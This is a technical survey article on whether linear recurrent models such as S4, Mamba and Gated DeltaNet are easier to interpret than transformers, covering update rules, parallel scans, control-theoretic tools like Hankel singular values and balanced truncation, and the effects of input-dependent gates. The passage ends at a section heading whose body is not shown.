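# Are Linear Recurrent Models Easier to Interpret than Transformers?

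## Linear recurrent models and the claim that they are easier to interpret

A linear recurrent model is a neural network that reads a sequence one element at a time and stores information about what it has read in a state of fixed size. At each step, the new state equals a matrix (or a single number) times the old state, plus a term computed from the current element. The family includes state space models such as S4 and Mamba, linear attention, and newer designs such as Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7. These models are mainly used in language models, where they replace some or all of the attention layers of a transformer, the dominant architecture in the field since the late 2010s.

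Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained network arrives at its outputs, in terms that people can check. Mathematicians understand linear systems well, so some authors expect linear recurrent models to be easier to explain than transformers. Others say they are more opaque, because the state combines all past inputs into one object and because researchers built most of their tools for transformers.

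### How a layer mixes tokens

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the model uses the output at each position to predict the next token. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (Chen, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as a mixer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The mixer moves information between positions, and the MLP, a small nonlinear network, processes each position on its own. Both add their result to the vector already there. In this scheme a transformer and a recurrent model differ only in the mixer, though the original Mamba combines the two operations in a single block.

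The transformer's mixer is softmax attention. Learned matrices turn the vector of token t into a query qₜ, a key kₜ and a value vₜ. The layer compares the query with the key of every token so far, exponentiates the results, scales them so that they add up to one, and uses them as weights in an average of the values:

oₜ = Σᵢ pₜᵢ vᵢ, with pₜᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ), where i and j run from 1 to t.

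A large pₜᵢ means that much of token i's value arrives at position t. Researchers can inspect these weights directly, which is one reason interpretability work on transformers started with them. But the model has to keep the key and value of every past token in memory (the KV cache), and the total computation grows with the square of the sequence length.

Linear attention is the clearest example of how a fixed-size state can replace that store. *MDN* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the derivation. Without the exponential and the scaling, the output becomes Σᵢ (qₜ·kᵢ) vᵢ. The query then factors out of the sum, so oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ, where Sₜ = Σᵢ kᵢvᵢᵀ is a matrix whose size does not depend on t. Each token adds kₜvₜᵀ to the state, and later tokens read from the state with their queries.

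If keys and values have 128 numbers each, the state holds 16,384 numbers however long the text is. The cache of a softmax layer reaches that size after 64 tokens and holds 25.6 million numbers after 100,000. If all the keys are at right angles to each other and have length one, a query equal to one of them returns exactly the value stored with it. But a space of 128 dimensions has room for only 128 such keys. With more keys, some must overlap, and a query equal to one of those returns a blend of values. *DSSMs* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for state space models, which compress an unbounded history into a finite state and so find exact copying and precise retrieval harder than attention does.

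### From nonlinear recurrence to hybrids

Recurrent networks that predate transformers, such as the long short-term memory (LSTM) from 1997 and the gated recurrent unit from 2014, also carry a state from token to token, but they pass the old state through a nonlinear function at each step. Martin and Cundy (2017) explain in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length* that this nonlinearity became a problem because it forces the hardware to process the sequence one element at a time, however many processors are available. Transformers don't have this step-by-step dependency, so they can compute all positions at once during training. At the sequence lengths people then used, that advantage outweighed the quadratic growth in computation with length.

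Martin and Cundy also pointed out that if the state depends only linearly on the previous state, a known algorithm, the parallel scan, can compute all the states in parallel. Their parallel code ran up to about 40 times faster than serial code for the same recurrence on sequences of 65,536 steps, but it was slower on sequences of 16 or 256 steps. They trained an LSTM-like network with a linear recurrence to recall the first of 1,048,576 inputs.

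A second line of work came from control theory. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it from HiPPO, a mathematical method for constructing transitions that preserve a summary of the input's history, to S4, which made such transitions practical for long sequences. S4 did very well on a set of long-range tasks where, as *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) notes, transformers had struggled. Language was harder for S4, which applies the same transition at every step, regardless of the token. *When control meets large language models* (2026) identifies selective copying, where a model must reproduce some tokens and ignore others, as a task on which such fixed systems fall short.

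Albert Gu and Tri Dao's Mamba (2023) dealt with this by computing gates from the current token. Mamba-2 (2024) used a simpler gate and made the link to linear attention explicit. Gated DeltaNet then added a way to overwrite old entries selectively. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces the newest model in the Mamba line, motivated by the cost of running transformers at inference time.

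None of these closed the retrieval gap. Huang and colleagues trained several architectures at 1.3 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. On commonsense tasks, the transformer, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet scored within a point of each other. On six tasks that require looking up information in the context, the transformer averaged 40.6% and the two recurrent models averaged 32.5% and 32.8%. At 400 million parameters, giving a Gated DeltaNet model one full-attention layer for every three recurrent layers raised its retrieval average from 22.9% to 33.4%, above the transformer's 30.4%.

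That result helps explain why the large language models that use recurrent layers today are mostly hybrids, which mix those layers with a smaller number of softmax-attention layers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the layouts of several. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear combines a variant of Gated DeltaNet with attention layers at regular intervals, and the company's later Kimi K3 is also a hybrid. Nvidia's Nemotron-H puts a few attention layers, somewhat irregularly spaced, among Mamba-2 layers, while Zyphra's Zamba2 inserts shared transformer blocks into a Mamba-2 stack. Su and colleagues examined checkpoints with 1.2 billion to 397 billion parameters. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) introduces another mix of Gated DeltaNet and attention,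 and proves that, under standard conjectures in complexity theory, such a hybrid can solve a task that neither type of layer can solve alone.

So a finding about recurrent layers usually concerns about three quarters of a current hybrid, or more, and never the whole of it.

### The update rules in one notation

The rules below all have the form new state = transition × old state + write. The state S is a matrix, and the layer reads from it by computing Sₜᵀqₜ. S4 and Mamba treat each channel (each coordinate of the token vector) separately, so for each channel the state is a vector s and the input is a single number xₜ. Greek letters with the subscript t are gates. The rules for matrix states follow Huang and colleagues, and the Mamba rule is the simplified form in *Motif-Mamba* (2026).

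| Model | Update rule | Transition |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention, for comparison | append (kₜ, vₜ) to the cache | none; the store grows |
| Fixed recurrence (S4) | sₜ = A sₜ₋₁ + b xₜ | one learned matrix, the same at every step |
| Plain linear attention | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ | the identity; nothing fades |
| Mamba | sₜ = exp(−ΔₜΛ) sₜ₋₁ + Δₜbₜxₜ | a separate number for each entry of the state |
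| Mamba-2 | Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ | one number for the whole matrix |
| Gated linear attention | Sₜ = Diag(αₜ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ | one number for each row |
| Gated DeltaNet | Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ | overall decay, plus erasure along the current key |
| RWKV-7 | Sₜ = (Diag(αₜ) − γₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ | decay for each row, plus erasure along the current key |

In Mamba, Λ is a diagonal matrix of learned positive numbers and Δₜ is a step size that the layer computes from the token. The larger Δₜ is, the more the layer shrinks the old state and the more strongly it writes new input, so a Δₜ near zero leaves the state almost unchanged.

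The Gated DeltaNet rule is simple to understand when rearranged as Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜ(vₜ − αₜSₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ. The term αₜSₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ is what the faded state currently returns for the key kₜ. The layer subtracts this from the new value vₜ and writes only the difference. When βₜ is one and the key has length one, reading with kₜ afterwards returns exactly vₜ, so the new value has replaced the old one. Mamba-2 cannot replace a value this way because it can only fade the whole state at once or add to it.

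In *MuonSSM*, Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2026) fit Mamba, DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and one other model into a single formula and conclude that they differ mainly in their choice of gates. This is useful for interpretation because an analysis that works on the shared formula has a fair chance of carrying over from one model to the next.

### The unrolled sum

Write the template as Sₜ = AₜSₜ₋₁ + Wₜ, with Aₜ for the transition and Wₜ for the write, and start from an empty state. Substituting each line into the next gives

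S₁ = W₁

S₂ = A₂W₁ + W₂

S₃ = A₃A₂W₁ + A₃W₂ + W₃

and in general

Sₜ = Σᵢ (AₜAₜ₋₁ ⋯ Aᵢ₊₁) Wᵢ.

The state is therefore a sum with one term for each past token, and each term is that token's write multiplied by all the transitions that came after it. A nonlinear recurrence, such as an LSTM, passes its state through a nonlinear function at every step, so no exact formula splits the final state into contributions from each token.

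For Mamba-2 the transitions are plain numbers, and reading with the query qₜ gives

oₜ = Σᵢ (αₜαₜ₋₁ ⋯ αᵢ₊₁) βᵢ (qₜ·kᵢ) vᵢ.

Like softmax attention, this formula is a weighted sum of values, with one weight for each pair of tokens. Unlike softmax weights, these weights need not add up to one, can be negative, and include an explicit factor for forgetting. If every gate is 0.9, a write from 20 steps back has kept about 12% of its strength. A single gate near zero erases nearly everything written before it. In a fixed recurrence, the product is a power of A, so the weight depends only on the distance between the two tokens and is the same for every text.

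In a gated model, the αs also depend on the tokens, so changing a token changes both its own write and the factor on every earlier write. The sum is exact for the given text, but it does not directly predict the result for a different text.

### Why a scan can compute the states in parallel

The same structure permits fast training. Each step is a map that takes the old state s to as + b, so a pair (a, b) describes it completely. Applying (a₁, b₁) and then (a₂, b₂) gives a₂(a₁s + b₁) + b₂, which is again a map of that form, with the pair

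(a₂a₁, a₂b₁ + b₂).

*Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026) states this composition rule and notes that it is associative, meaning that the grouping of steps does not change the result. Merging three steps gives (a₃a₂a₁, a₃a₂b₁ + a₃b₂ + b₃) whether one starts with the first two or the last two. Different processors can therefore merge different stretches of the sequence at the same time.

With a transition of 0.5 and the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, a step-by-step computation starting from zero gives the states 1, 0.5·1 + 2 = 2.5, 0.5·2.5 + 3 = 4.25 and 0.5·4.25 + 4 = 6.125. A scan instead starts from the pairs (0.5, 1), (0.5, 2), (0.5, 3) and (0.5, 4). In the first round, one processor merges the first two pairs into (0.25, 2.5) while another merges the last two into (0.25, 5.5). In the second round, merging these two results gives the final state, 0.25·2.5 + 5.5 = 6.125, and merging (0.25, 2.5)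 with the third original pair gives the third state, 0.5·2.5 + 3 = 4.25. Four tokens take two rounds, and 1,024 tokens would take about ten.

With a nonlinear step such as tanh(0.5s + x), two steps in a row give tanh(0.5·tanh(0.5s + x₁) + x₂), which no single pair of numbers can describe, and the expression gets longer with every further step. *Riccati State Space Models* (2026) states more generally that composing two updates from an arbitrary nonlinear family does not yield a map with the same fixed-size description. Some methods approximate the nonlinear steps by linear ones and repeat the scan until the answer settles, which requires several scans instead of one.

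The argument still holds when the pairs differ. Smith, Warrington and Linderman (2022), in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling*, used this in S5, a successor to S4. S4 trains through a convolution, which needs the same transition at every step, whereas a scan accepts a different one each time. Mamba could therefore add gates and still train in parallel. Its gates depend on the layer's input and not on the state, so the layer can compute all of them before the scan begins.

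The scan does restrict the transitions in another way. Merging two steps means multiplying two transition matrices, which takes on the order of n³ operations for dense matrices and n for diagonal ones, where n is the number of entries in the state. This is why the transitions in the table are either diagonal or diagonal with a small correction along one key. Their simplicity helps an analyst, but it is largely a by-product of making the scan run efficiently on hardware.

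### What it means to interpret such a model

Several kinds of interpretability method are common. Attribution assigns shares of an output to the input tokens, and can show, for example, which earlier word made the model predict "Paris". Feature methods look for directions in a layer's activations that represent something recognisable, such as a language or a topic. They commonly use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few such directions. Circuit analysis looks for small sets of components that together carry out an identifiable algorithm. The best-known example is the induction head in transformers, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it.

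Causal intervention is the check on the other three. Researchers change, delete or transplant an internal quantity and measure the effect on the output. *Refit the Probe* (2026) counts such interventions among the field's standard tools, along with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that test whether a piece of information is present in the activations. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so finding it is only weak evidence that it affects the output.

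### The disagreement

The argument that linear recurrent models are easier to interpret rests on their linear dynamics. *An explicit operator explains end-to-end computation in the modern neural networks* (2026) credits state space models with potentially substantial advantages in interpretability over transformers, because their internal dynamics are "linear and therefore mathematically solvable". The paper qualifies this claim, because a full model alternates linear recurrences with nonlinear operations. It states that nobody had explained a full model from end to end before the framework it presents.

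By contrast, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, ICML 2026) calls state space models "a more opaque architecture", on the grounds that their recurrent structure lacks the explicit neuron representations on which much transformer research has concentrated. This seems overstated, since Mamba has activations that researchers can record and alter, and Mohan and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on them.

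Two other sceptical arguments are stronger. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) observes that Mamba has no attention matrix, so nobody can inspect one to find out which tokens influenced a word; the influence travels through the state. The unrolled sum partly answers this, because it recovers a table of weights after the fact. *HiPPO Zoo* (2026) objects that in Mamba-type models, learned, input-dependent updates produce the memory, which makes it hard to tell what the state stores and with what priority. A trained Mamba has no formula for this, as HiPPO did.

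Part of the dispute is about how much each kind of model has been studied, rather than about architecture. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) notes that most interpretability research is still on transformers, even though tools for Mamba exist, and leaves open how a fixed-size state affects the concepts a model learns. Control theory is an obvious source of methods for linear systems, but the review *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) reports that control techniques have yet to be used on state space models. That slightly overstates the gap, given the 2025 controllability study. The evidence on transformers is also incomplete. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), the evidence that attention heads implement interpretable algorithms is strongest in small models, and the claim has not been established at the scale of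 the leading ones.

Supporters of the claim seldom address the fact that an attention layer is also linear in its value vectors if the softmax weights pₜᵢ are held fixed at what they were on one text. An analyst who holds Mamba's gates fixed to get a linear system is doing the same thing, so linearity alone cannot show that Mamba is easier to interpret. A gain in interpretability is real if it yields a verified finding or a guarantee that a transformer of equal size does not yield, or yields only with more effort. A proven bound on how long a layer can retain an input would count, provided that it holds for the trained model and that attention permits nothing comparable. Readable features from a sparse autoencoder would not count if the same autoencoder finds equally readable features in a transformer.

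## What can be proved when the recurrence is fixed

A fixed recurrence, such as a layer of S4 or S5, has a proven bound on how long it can retain an input. Its transition is the same at every step, and control engineers have studied such systems for decades. Three learned quantities determine the behavior of a single channel: the transition A, the write vector b, and a row vector c that turns the state into the output, yₜ = c sₜ.

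### Modes and responses

Most recent fixed-recurrence layers have a diagonal transition, so the layer multiplies each entry of the state by its own number λ at every step. These numbers are the eigenvalues of A, and each one defines a mode. If the layer receives a single 1 followed by zeros, its output k steps later is

hₖ = c₁b₁λ₁ᵏ + c₂b₂λ₂ᵏ + … + cₙbₙλₙᵏ.

The impulse response h₀, h₁, h₂, … is the recurrence's output when the input is 1 at the first step and 0 afterwards. Because the rule is linear and never changes, the output for any other input is a sum of shifted and scaled copies of this sequence, yₜ = h₀xₜ + h₁xₜ₋₁ + h₂xₜ₋₂ + …. Measuring the impulse response is therefore enough to determine how the recurrence responds to every possible input.

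A mode with a smaller λ fades faster. Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, which make the mode oscillate as it fades. In *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025) write each pair as a rotation by a fixed angle combined with shrinkage by a factor ρ. They keep ρ below one during training, so every stored input fades.

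Suppose a layer has two modes with eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.99. Both receive the input at full strength, and the output weights the first by 1 and the second by 0.1.

| Tokens since the input | First mode, 0.5ᵏ | Second mode, 0.1 × 0.99ᵏ | Impulse response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.100 | 1.100 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.095 | 0.126 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.091 |
| 100 | below 0.001 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| 300 | below 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

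The first mode has almost vanished after ten tokens, while the second takes 69 tokens to lose half its strength. *Decision S4* (2023), which uses S4 layers for reinforcement learning, notes that eigenvalue sizes control which range of inputs reaches each state entry, but that a more accurate view has to include the read-out. For example, if c₂ were zero, the second mode would hold inputs for hundreds of steps without affecting the output.

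The frequency response measures how much the same layer amplifies inputs that oscillate at different rates. For a constant input, the gain of a mode is cb/(1 − λ), or 2 for the first mode and 10 for the second. For an input that flips sign at every token, it is cb/(1 + λ), or 0.67 and 0.05. The second, slower mode therefore dominates the response to steady inputs but contributes little to the response to rapidly changing ones.

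Even when a system is fully solved, the analyst has to decide what makes a mode important. *AIRE-Prune* (Padhy, Camacho and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) scores a mode by the total squared output that follows a single impulse, c²b²/(1 − λ²), which is 1.33 for the fast mode and 0.50 for the slow one. *Layer-Adaptive State Pruning for Deep State Space Models* (2024) bases its score on the largest gain at any frequency, which is 2 for the fast mode and 10 for the slow one. Both formulas are exact, but they rank the two modes in opposite orders.

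### What nonlinear networks offer instead

A nonlinear recurrent network has no single impulse response that covers all inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025) describes the common way to analyse such a network. This method finds fixed points, which are states that the update leaves unchanged, and approximates the update around each one by a matrix, the Jacobian. The Jacobian's eigenvalues work like the λs above, but only for small displacements from that fixed point. Each fixed point has its own Jacobian, whereas in a linear recurrence the Jacobian is A everywhere.

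Researchers have used the method to show that networks trained to classify sentiment add up evidence along a line of fixed points. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (Abulikemu, Radmard and colleagues, 2025) still uses it, measuring the stability of a network's working memory by the largest Jacobian eigenvalues.

But Torre and colleagues also ran into the limits of linearisation. They trained small networks to reproduce the output of hidden Markov models, random processes that jump between discrete states. Without input, the networks' activity always settled at one fixed point, but with random input it moved along closed orbits. Linearising around the fixed point gave only "limited insight" into these orbits, so the researchers had to start many short runs from different places in the state space, then intervene on individual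 neurons to confirm the mechanism. This problem cannot arise with a fixed linear recurrence, because its impulse response determines how it responds to random input.

### Gramians and Hankel singular values

Scoring modes one at a time ignores that two modes with similar eigenvalues can duplicate or cancel each other. Looking at individual state entries is also a problem because, as Massaroli, Poli and colleagues (2023) point out in *Laughing Hyena Distillery*, infinitely many choices of A, b and c describe the same system. For any invertible matrix T, replacing them with T⁻¹AT, T⁻¹b and cT can change what each state entry holds without changing any output.

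Control theory deals with both problems through two matrices called Gramians:

P = Σₖ Aᵏ b bᵀ (Aᵀ)ᵏ and Q = Σₖ (Aᵀ)ᵏ cᵀ c Aᵏ, with k running from 0 to infinity.

The controllability Gramian P measures how strongly inputs can drive each direction of the state, and the observability Gramian Q measures how strongly each direction affects later outputs. *Model Compression Method for S4 with Diagonal State Space Layers* (Ezoe and Sato, 2024) explains both in terms of a signal's energy, the sum of its squared values over time. Driving the state from zero to s takes an input with energy of at least sᵀP⁻¹s. A layer that starts in state s and receives no further input produces an output with energy sᵀQs.

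A direction is worth keeping if inputs reach it easily and outputs depend on it. The Hankel singular values combine the two conditions:

σᵢ = the square root of the i-th largest eigenvalue of PQ.

These values don't depend on the choice of T, so they are properties of the layer itself. The number of nonzero values is the size of the smallest state that can reproduce the layer exactly. In the two-mode example, the values are 5.13 and 1.23.

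### Balanced truncation

Balanced truncation uses these values to shrink a layer:

1. Compute P and Q from the trained A, b and c, by solving the linear equations P = APAᵀ + bbᵀ and Q = AᵀQA + cᵀc.
2. Compute the Hankel singular values and sort them from largest to smallest.
3. Find the T that turns both Gramians into the same diagonal matrix, with the σs on its diagonal. Each new state entry is now exactly as easy to drive as it is to observe.
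4. Keep the first r entries and delete the rest, with their rows and columns.
5. Diagonalise the smaller transition again, so that a parallel scan stays cheap.

The reduced layer is stable, and for every input sequence x its output ŷ satisfies

‖y − ŷ‖ ≤ 2(σᵣ₊₁ + … + σₙ) ‖x‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the energy. In words, the error is at most twice the sum of the discarded singular values, relative to the size of the input. Ezoe and Sato also give a lower limit: the worst-case relative error is at least σᵣ₊₁.

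For the two-mode layer, keeping one state guarantees an error of at most 2 × 1.23 = 2.46. The procedure returns a single mode with eigenvalue 0.977. Its gain for a constant input is 9.8, compared with 12 for the original, so the error of 2.2 is within the guarantee. But the new eigenvalue matches neither of the original modes. The reduced layer loses half of an input in 30 tokens instead of 69, and after 300 tokens its response is 0.0002 instead of 0.005. Even with the guarantee met, the smaller layer is therefore misleading about how long the original retains an input.

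### Compressing trained layers

The first attempts on trained models had mixed results. Massaroli and colleagues worked with H3 and Hyena, language models whose layers apply long fixed filters, and replaced each filter with a small recurrence. In a model with 154 million parameters, accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, was 43.2% before the replacement, 43.1% with 16 states per filter, and zero with 8. The Hankel singular values had correctly indicated that 16 states would be enough.

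But those recurrences came from fitting modes by gradient descent. When the same researchers tried balanced truncation itself, the error did not fall steadily as they kept more states, and some layers showed signs of numerical instability. Neither result contradicts the theorem. The theorem limits the error at each size but doesn't require every added state to reduce it, and the instability is a problem with the computation.

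Ezoe and Sato applied balanced truncation to an S4-type model that classifies IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. Few of its Hankel singular values were small, so the theory predicted that compression would damage the model. Reducing it from 128 states to 64 cut accuracy from 82.2% to 50.1%, which is chance. When they retrained the model from an 8-state version, it reached 84.1%, an improvement over the original that the theory does not explain.

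Two studies from 2025 therefore changed how models were trained. In *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025) truncated the layers to a smaller state while the model was still learning, mostly within the first tenth of training. They used the linear recurrent unit, another fixed recurrence, and compared the compressed models with ones that had the small state from the start. The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, of their most heavily compressed models.

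| Task | State size, before and after | Compressed | Small from the start | Full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images as pixel sequences) | 384 → 57 | 84.4 | 78.2 | 86.5 |
| sMNIST (digits as pixel sequences) | 256 → 13 | 95.9 | 92.6 | 97.3 |
| ListOps (nested list operations) | 256 → 82 | 51.8 | 46.3 | 49.7 |
| AAN (matching related papers) | 256 → 84 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 192 → 95 | 82.2 | 82.7 | 84.7 |
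| Pathfinder (are two points connected?) | 256 → 35 | 96.6 | 97.3 | 98.3 |

The method helped on the first three tasks and not on the others. Chahine and colleagues explain that it can only help where a larger state improves accuracy, and that a larger state barely does so on AAN and Pathfinder. The method also assumes that directions that look unimportant early in training stay unimportant. They observed this in their experiments but could not prove it.

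Schwerdtner and colleagues instead add the sum of the Hankel singular values to the training loss, which pushes the model towards layers that a few directions can describe. After training, they removed 80% of the states. On digits (128 states cut to about 26), the model's accuracy was 98.9%, against 11.1% for a model trained without the penalty and cut by the same amount. On greyscale CIFAR-10 (384 to about 77), it was 81.4% against 21.1%, and on IMDb (192 to about 38), 87.0% against 51.3%. On Path-X, a version of Pathfinder with 16,384 pixels, the penalised model scored 87.7% after losing 60% of its states, but only 54.0%, close to chance, after losing 80%.

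The results for unpenalised models matter more for interpretability, because an analyst usually gets a model that someone else has already trained, and no change of coordinates can make its Hankel singular values smaller. Padhy and colleagues are more optimistic about ordinary models. They removed 60.8% of the states of S5 models on average, without retraining, and lost 0.29% of accuracy. The task seems to matter a lot. In the figures that Schwerdtner and colleagues collected for the 2024 pruning method, removing 60% of the states left accuracy at 88.5% on IMDb but only 62.9% on CIFAR-10.

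### From one layer to the whole model

All these guarantees concern the map from one layer's input sequence to its output sequence. A real model puts nonlinear functions and normalisation between the layers, and an error in the first layer passes through all the others. *A Deep State-Space Model Compression Method using Upper Bound on Output Error* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2025) derives an error bound for a complete stack of layers with quadratic nonlinearities. In this bound, each later layer multiplies an earlier error by a factor of 1 + c√L, where L is the sequence length and c depends on the layer and the size of its inputs. If c were 1 and the sequence had 4,096 tokens, each layer would contribute a factor of 65, and five layers would multiply the error bound by more than a billion.

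A bound like that can be true but uninformative about a particular model. Sakamoto and Sato use it mainly as a guide to where states are most valuable, namely the early layers. They removed about 60% of an IMDb model's parameters without retraining and kept its performance, but the evidence for this is the measured accuracy, as with any other pruning method.

Researchers who start from nonlinear networks face the same difficulty. *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests* (2026) borrows the idea of keeping only directions that are both reachable and relevant to the output, but states that the classical theory doesn't apply directly to deep networks. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) shrinks the linear part of a nonlinear recurrent network and proves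 that the reduced network stays stable, but doesn't bound the output error.

Shrinking the state also doesn't explain how a model solves its task. The penalised Path-X model still classifies well with about 102 states per layer, and we can list how fast each mode fades and how it oscillates. But that list doesn't show what the input channels represent or how the layers together determine whether two points are connected. Truncation does provide modest causal evidence. If the model stays accurate after a direction is deleted, that direction wasn't necessary for the task.

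### Is there a comparable guarantee for attention?

Massaroli and colleagues could not apply balanced truncation to the attention layer in their H3 model, because softmax attention has neither a fixed impulse response nor a fixed-size state to truncate.

Attention does permit a different guarantee, which follows from basic linear algebra. The value and output matrices of an attention head combine into one matrix W, so the head adds Σᵢ pᵢWxᵢ to its position, where xᵢ is the input vector of token i. If we replace W with its best rank-r approximation and leave the queries and keys unchanged, then for every text the head's output changes by at most the first discarded singular value of W times the length of the longest input vector. This is because the weights pᵢ are positive and add up to one. The guarantee limits what kind of information the head can move, but not how far back the head can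 reach.

One advantage of a fixed recurrence is that an analyst can bound the influence of past inputs from the parameters alone. The influence of an input from k steps back is at most Σₙ |cₙbₙ| |λₙ|ᵏ times its size. An ordinary softmax head has no comparable limit, because it can put nearly all its weight on a token at any distance. Once the model has processed a text, the attention weights do give a bound, but only for that text. Dropping tokens with a combined weight of ε, and rescaling the rest, changes the head's output by at most 2ε times the length of the longest value vector. Sliding-window attention does have a fixed limit, because nothing outside the window can reach the head.

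By the standard set out earlier, the retention bound is an improvement over full attention at the level of a single layer. The bound requires eigenvalues that stay the same from token to token, but the gates in Mamba and its successors make them vary.

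## What input-dependent gates do to linearity

In Mamba and its successors, how long a layer retains an input depends on the text, and the parameters set only an upper limit. Normalisation limits the length of the vector from which a layer computes its gates, so each decay gate has a maximum value below one. The resulting limit on retention may be of little use, because a maximum of 0.9999 allows a stored input to take 6,931 tokens to lose half its strength, even if the layer forgets within ten tokens on almost every real text. A tighter bound requires the gates' actual values on a particular text, just as a bound for softmax attention requires its weights.

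### What exactly is linear

Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, require a linear recurrence to be linear in the old state only. The transition A(xₜ) and the write b(xₜ) can be complicated functions of xₜ, the layer's input vector at token t, with exponentials and square roots in them. For a gated layer this means:

- For a given text, the new state is linear in the old state, apart from the added write. If the old state were larger by δ, the new one would be larger by A(xₜ)δ, however large δ is.
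- If the gates, keys and queries keep the values they had on that text, the output is linear in the written values vᵢ. Doubling one value doubles its contribution and leaves the others alone.
- The map from the input vectors x₁, …, xₜ to the output is not linear.

Doubling every input vector doubles the output of a fixed recurrence. In plain linear attention, the query, key and value all double, so the output grows eightfold. In a gated layer, the gates change too, so the output does not scale by a single factor.

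Each gate is a simple function on its own. *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues, 2026) gives its general form as a learned weighted sum of the entries of xₜ, passed through a fixed curve such as the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). But above the first layer, xₜ contains the results of all earlier layers, including any information they carried over from earlier tokens.

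The update stays linear in the state only because the gates don't depend on the state, and this restriction can hurt performance on some tasks. *Where Should a Gate Look?* (2026) compares gates computed from the state with gates computed from the input, using small models with diagonal transitions. State-based gates appeared essential for an induction task, while input-based gates did better at selective copying when the models had to recall five tokens. For linear attention, *SDG* (2026) proposes extra gates that depend on the state only at the boundaries between chunks of text, so the update remains linear within each chunk.

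### The rest of the block

A real model surrounds the recurrence with other nonlinear operations. *On the Expressivity of Selective State-Space Layers* (Cohen-Karlik, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) writes out the Mamba block, and *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) lists the parts of a Gated DeltaNet block. Together, the two blocks contain the following.

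| Part | What it computes | What an analyst can hold fixed to make it linear |
|---|---|---|
| Short convolution with activation | a weighted sum over the last few tokens in each channel, then usually z·σ(z), a function called SiLU | the factor σ(z) |
| Recurrence | the state update and the read-out | gates, keys and queries |
| Output gate | the recurrence's output times a function of xₜ, entry by entry | the gate's values |
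| Normalisation | a vector divided by a measure of its size | the divisor |
| Feed-forward layer (MLP) | a nonlinear function of each position | the activation factors |

The short convolution also gives the layer memory outside its recurrent state. The Gated DeltaNet model in the Mamba-3 study keeps 8,192 numbers in its recurrent state and another 2,048 in the convolution's cache.

### A gate that cancels or reverses an effect

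Take a recurrence with a single number as its state:

new state = g × old state + (1 − g) × u, with g = σ(u).

The input u affects the new state in two ways, as the value the layer writes and by setting the gate. Bouhadjar and colleagues use the term "complementary gating" for this kind of coupling between what the layer keeps and what it writes, and they list Mamba, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet as models that use it.

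A frozen-gate analysis holds g at its observed value, so u affects the new state only through the write, with sensitivity 1 − g. The true sensitivity also includes the effect through the gate, which is the slope of the logistic function, g(1 − g), times the old state minus u. At u = 0, the gate is 0.5 and its slope is 0.25.

| Old state | New state | Frozen-gate sensitivity to u | Gate path | True sensitivity |
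|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −3 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| −2 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

When the old state is −2, a small increase in u writes a slightly larger value but also preserves more of the negative state, and the two effects cancel. When the old state is −6, the gate's effect is larger, so raising u from 0 to 0.1 lowers the new state from −3 to about −3.10, whereas the frozen analysis predicts a rise to −2.95.

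The frozen analysis gives 0.5 in every row because it ignores what the state contained. It is still exactly right that a small change in the old state changes the new state by g times as much. So it correctly describes how a layer carries information forward, but it can be wrong about a token's effect when it arrives.

For a given distance between the old state and the input, the gate path is strongest at g = 0.5 and weakens as the gate approaches 0 or 1. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) logged write gates that averaged about 0.5, so we can't assume that trained gates are close to 0 or 1.

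### Why analysts freeze the gates anyway

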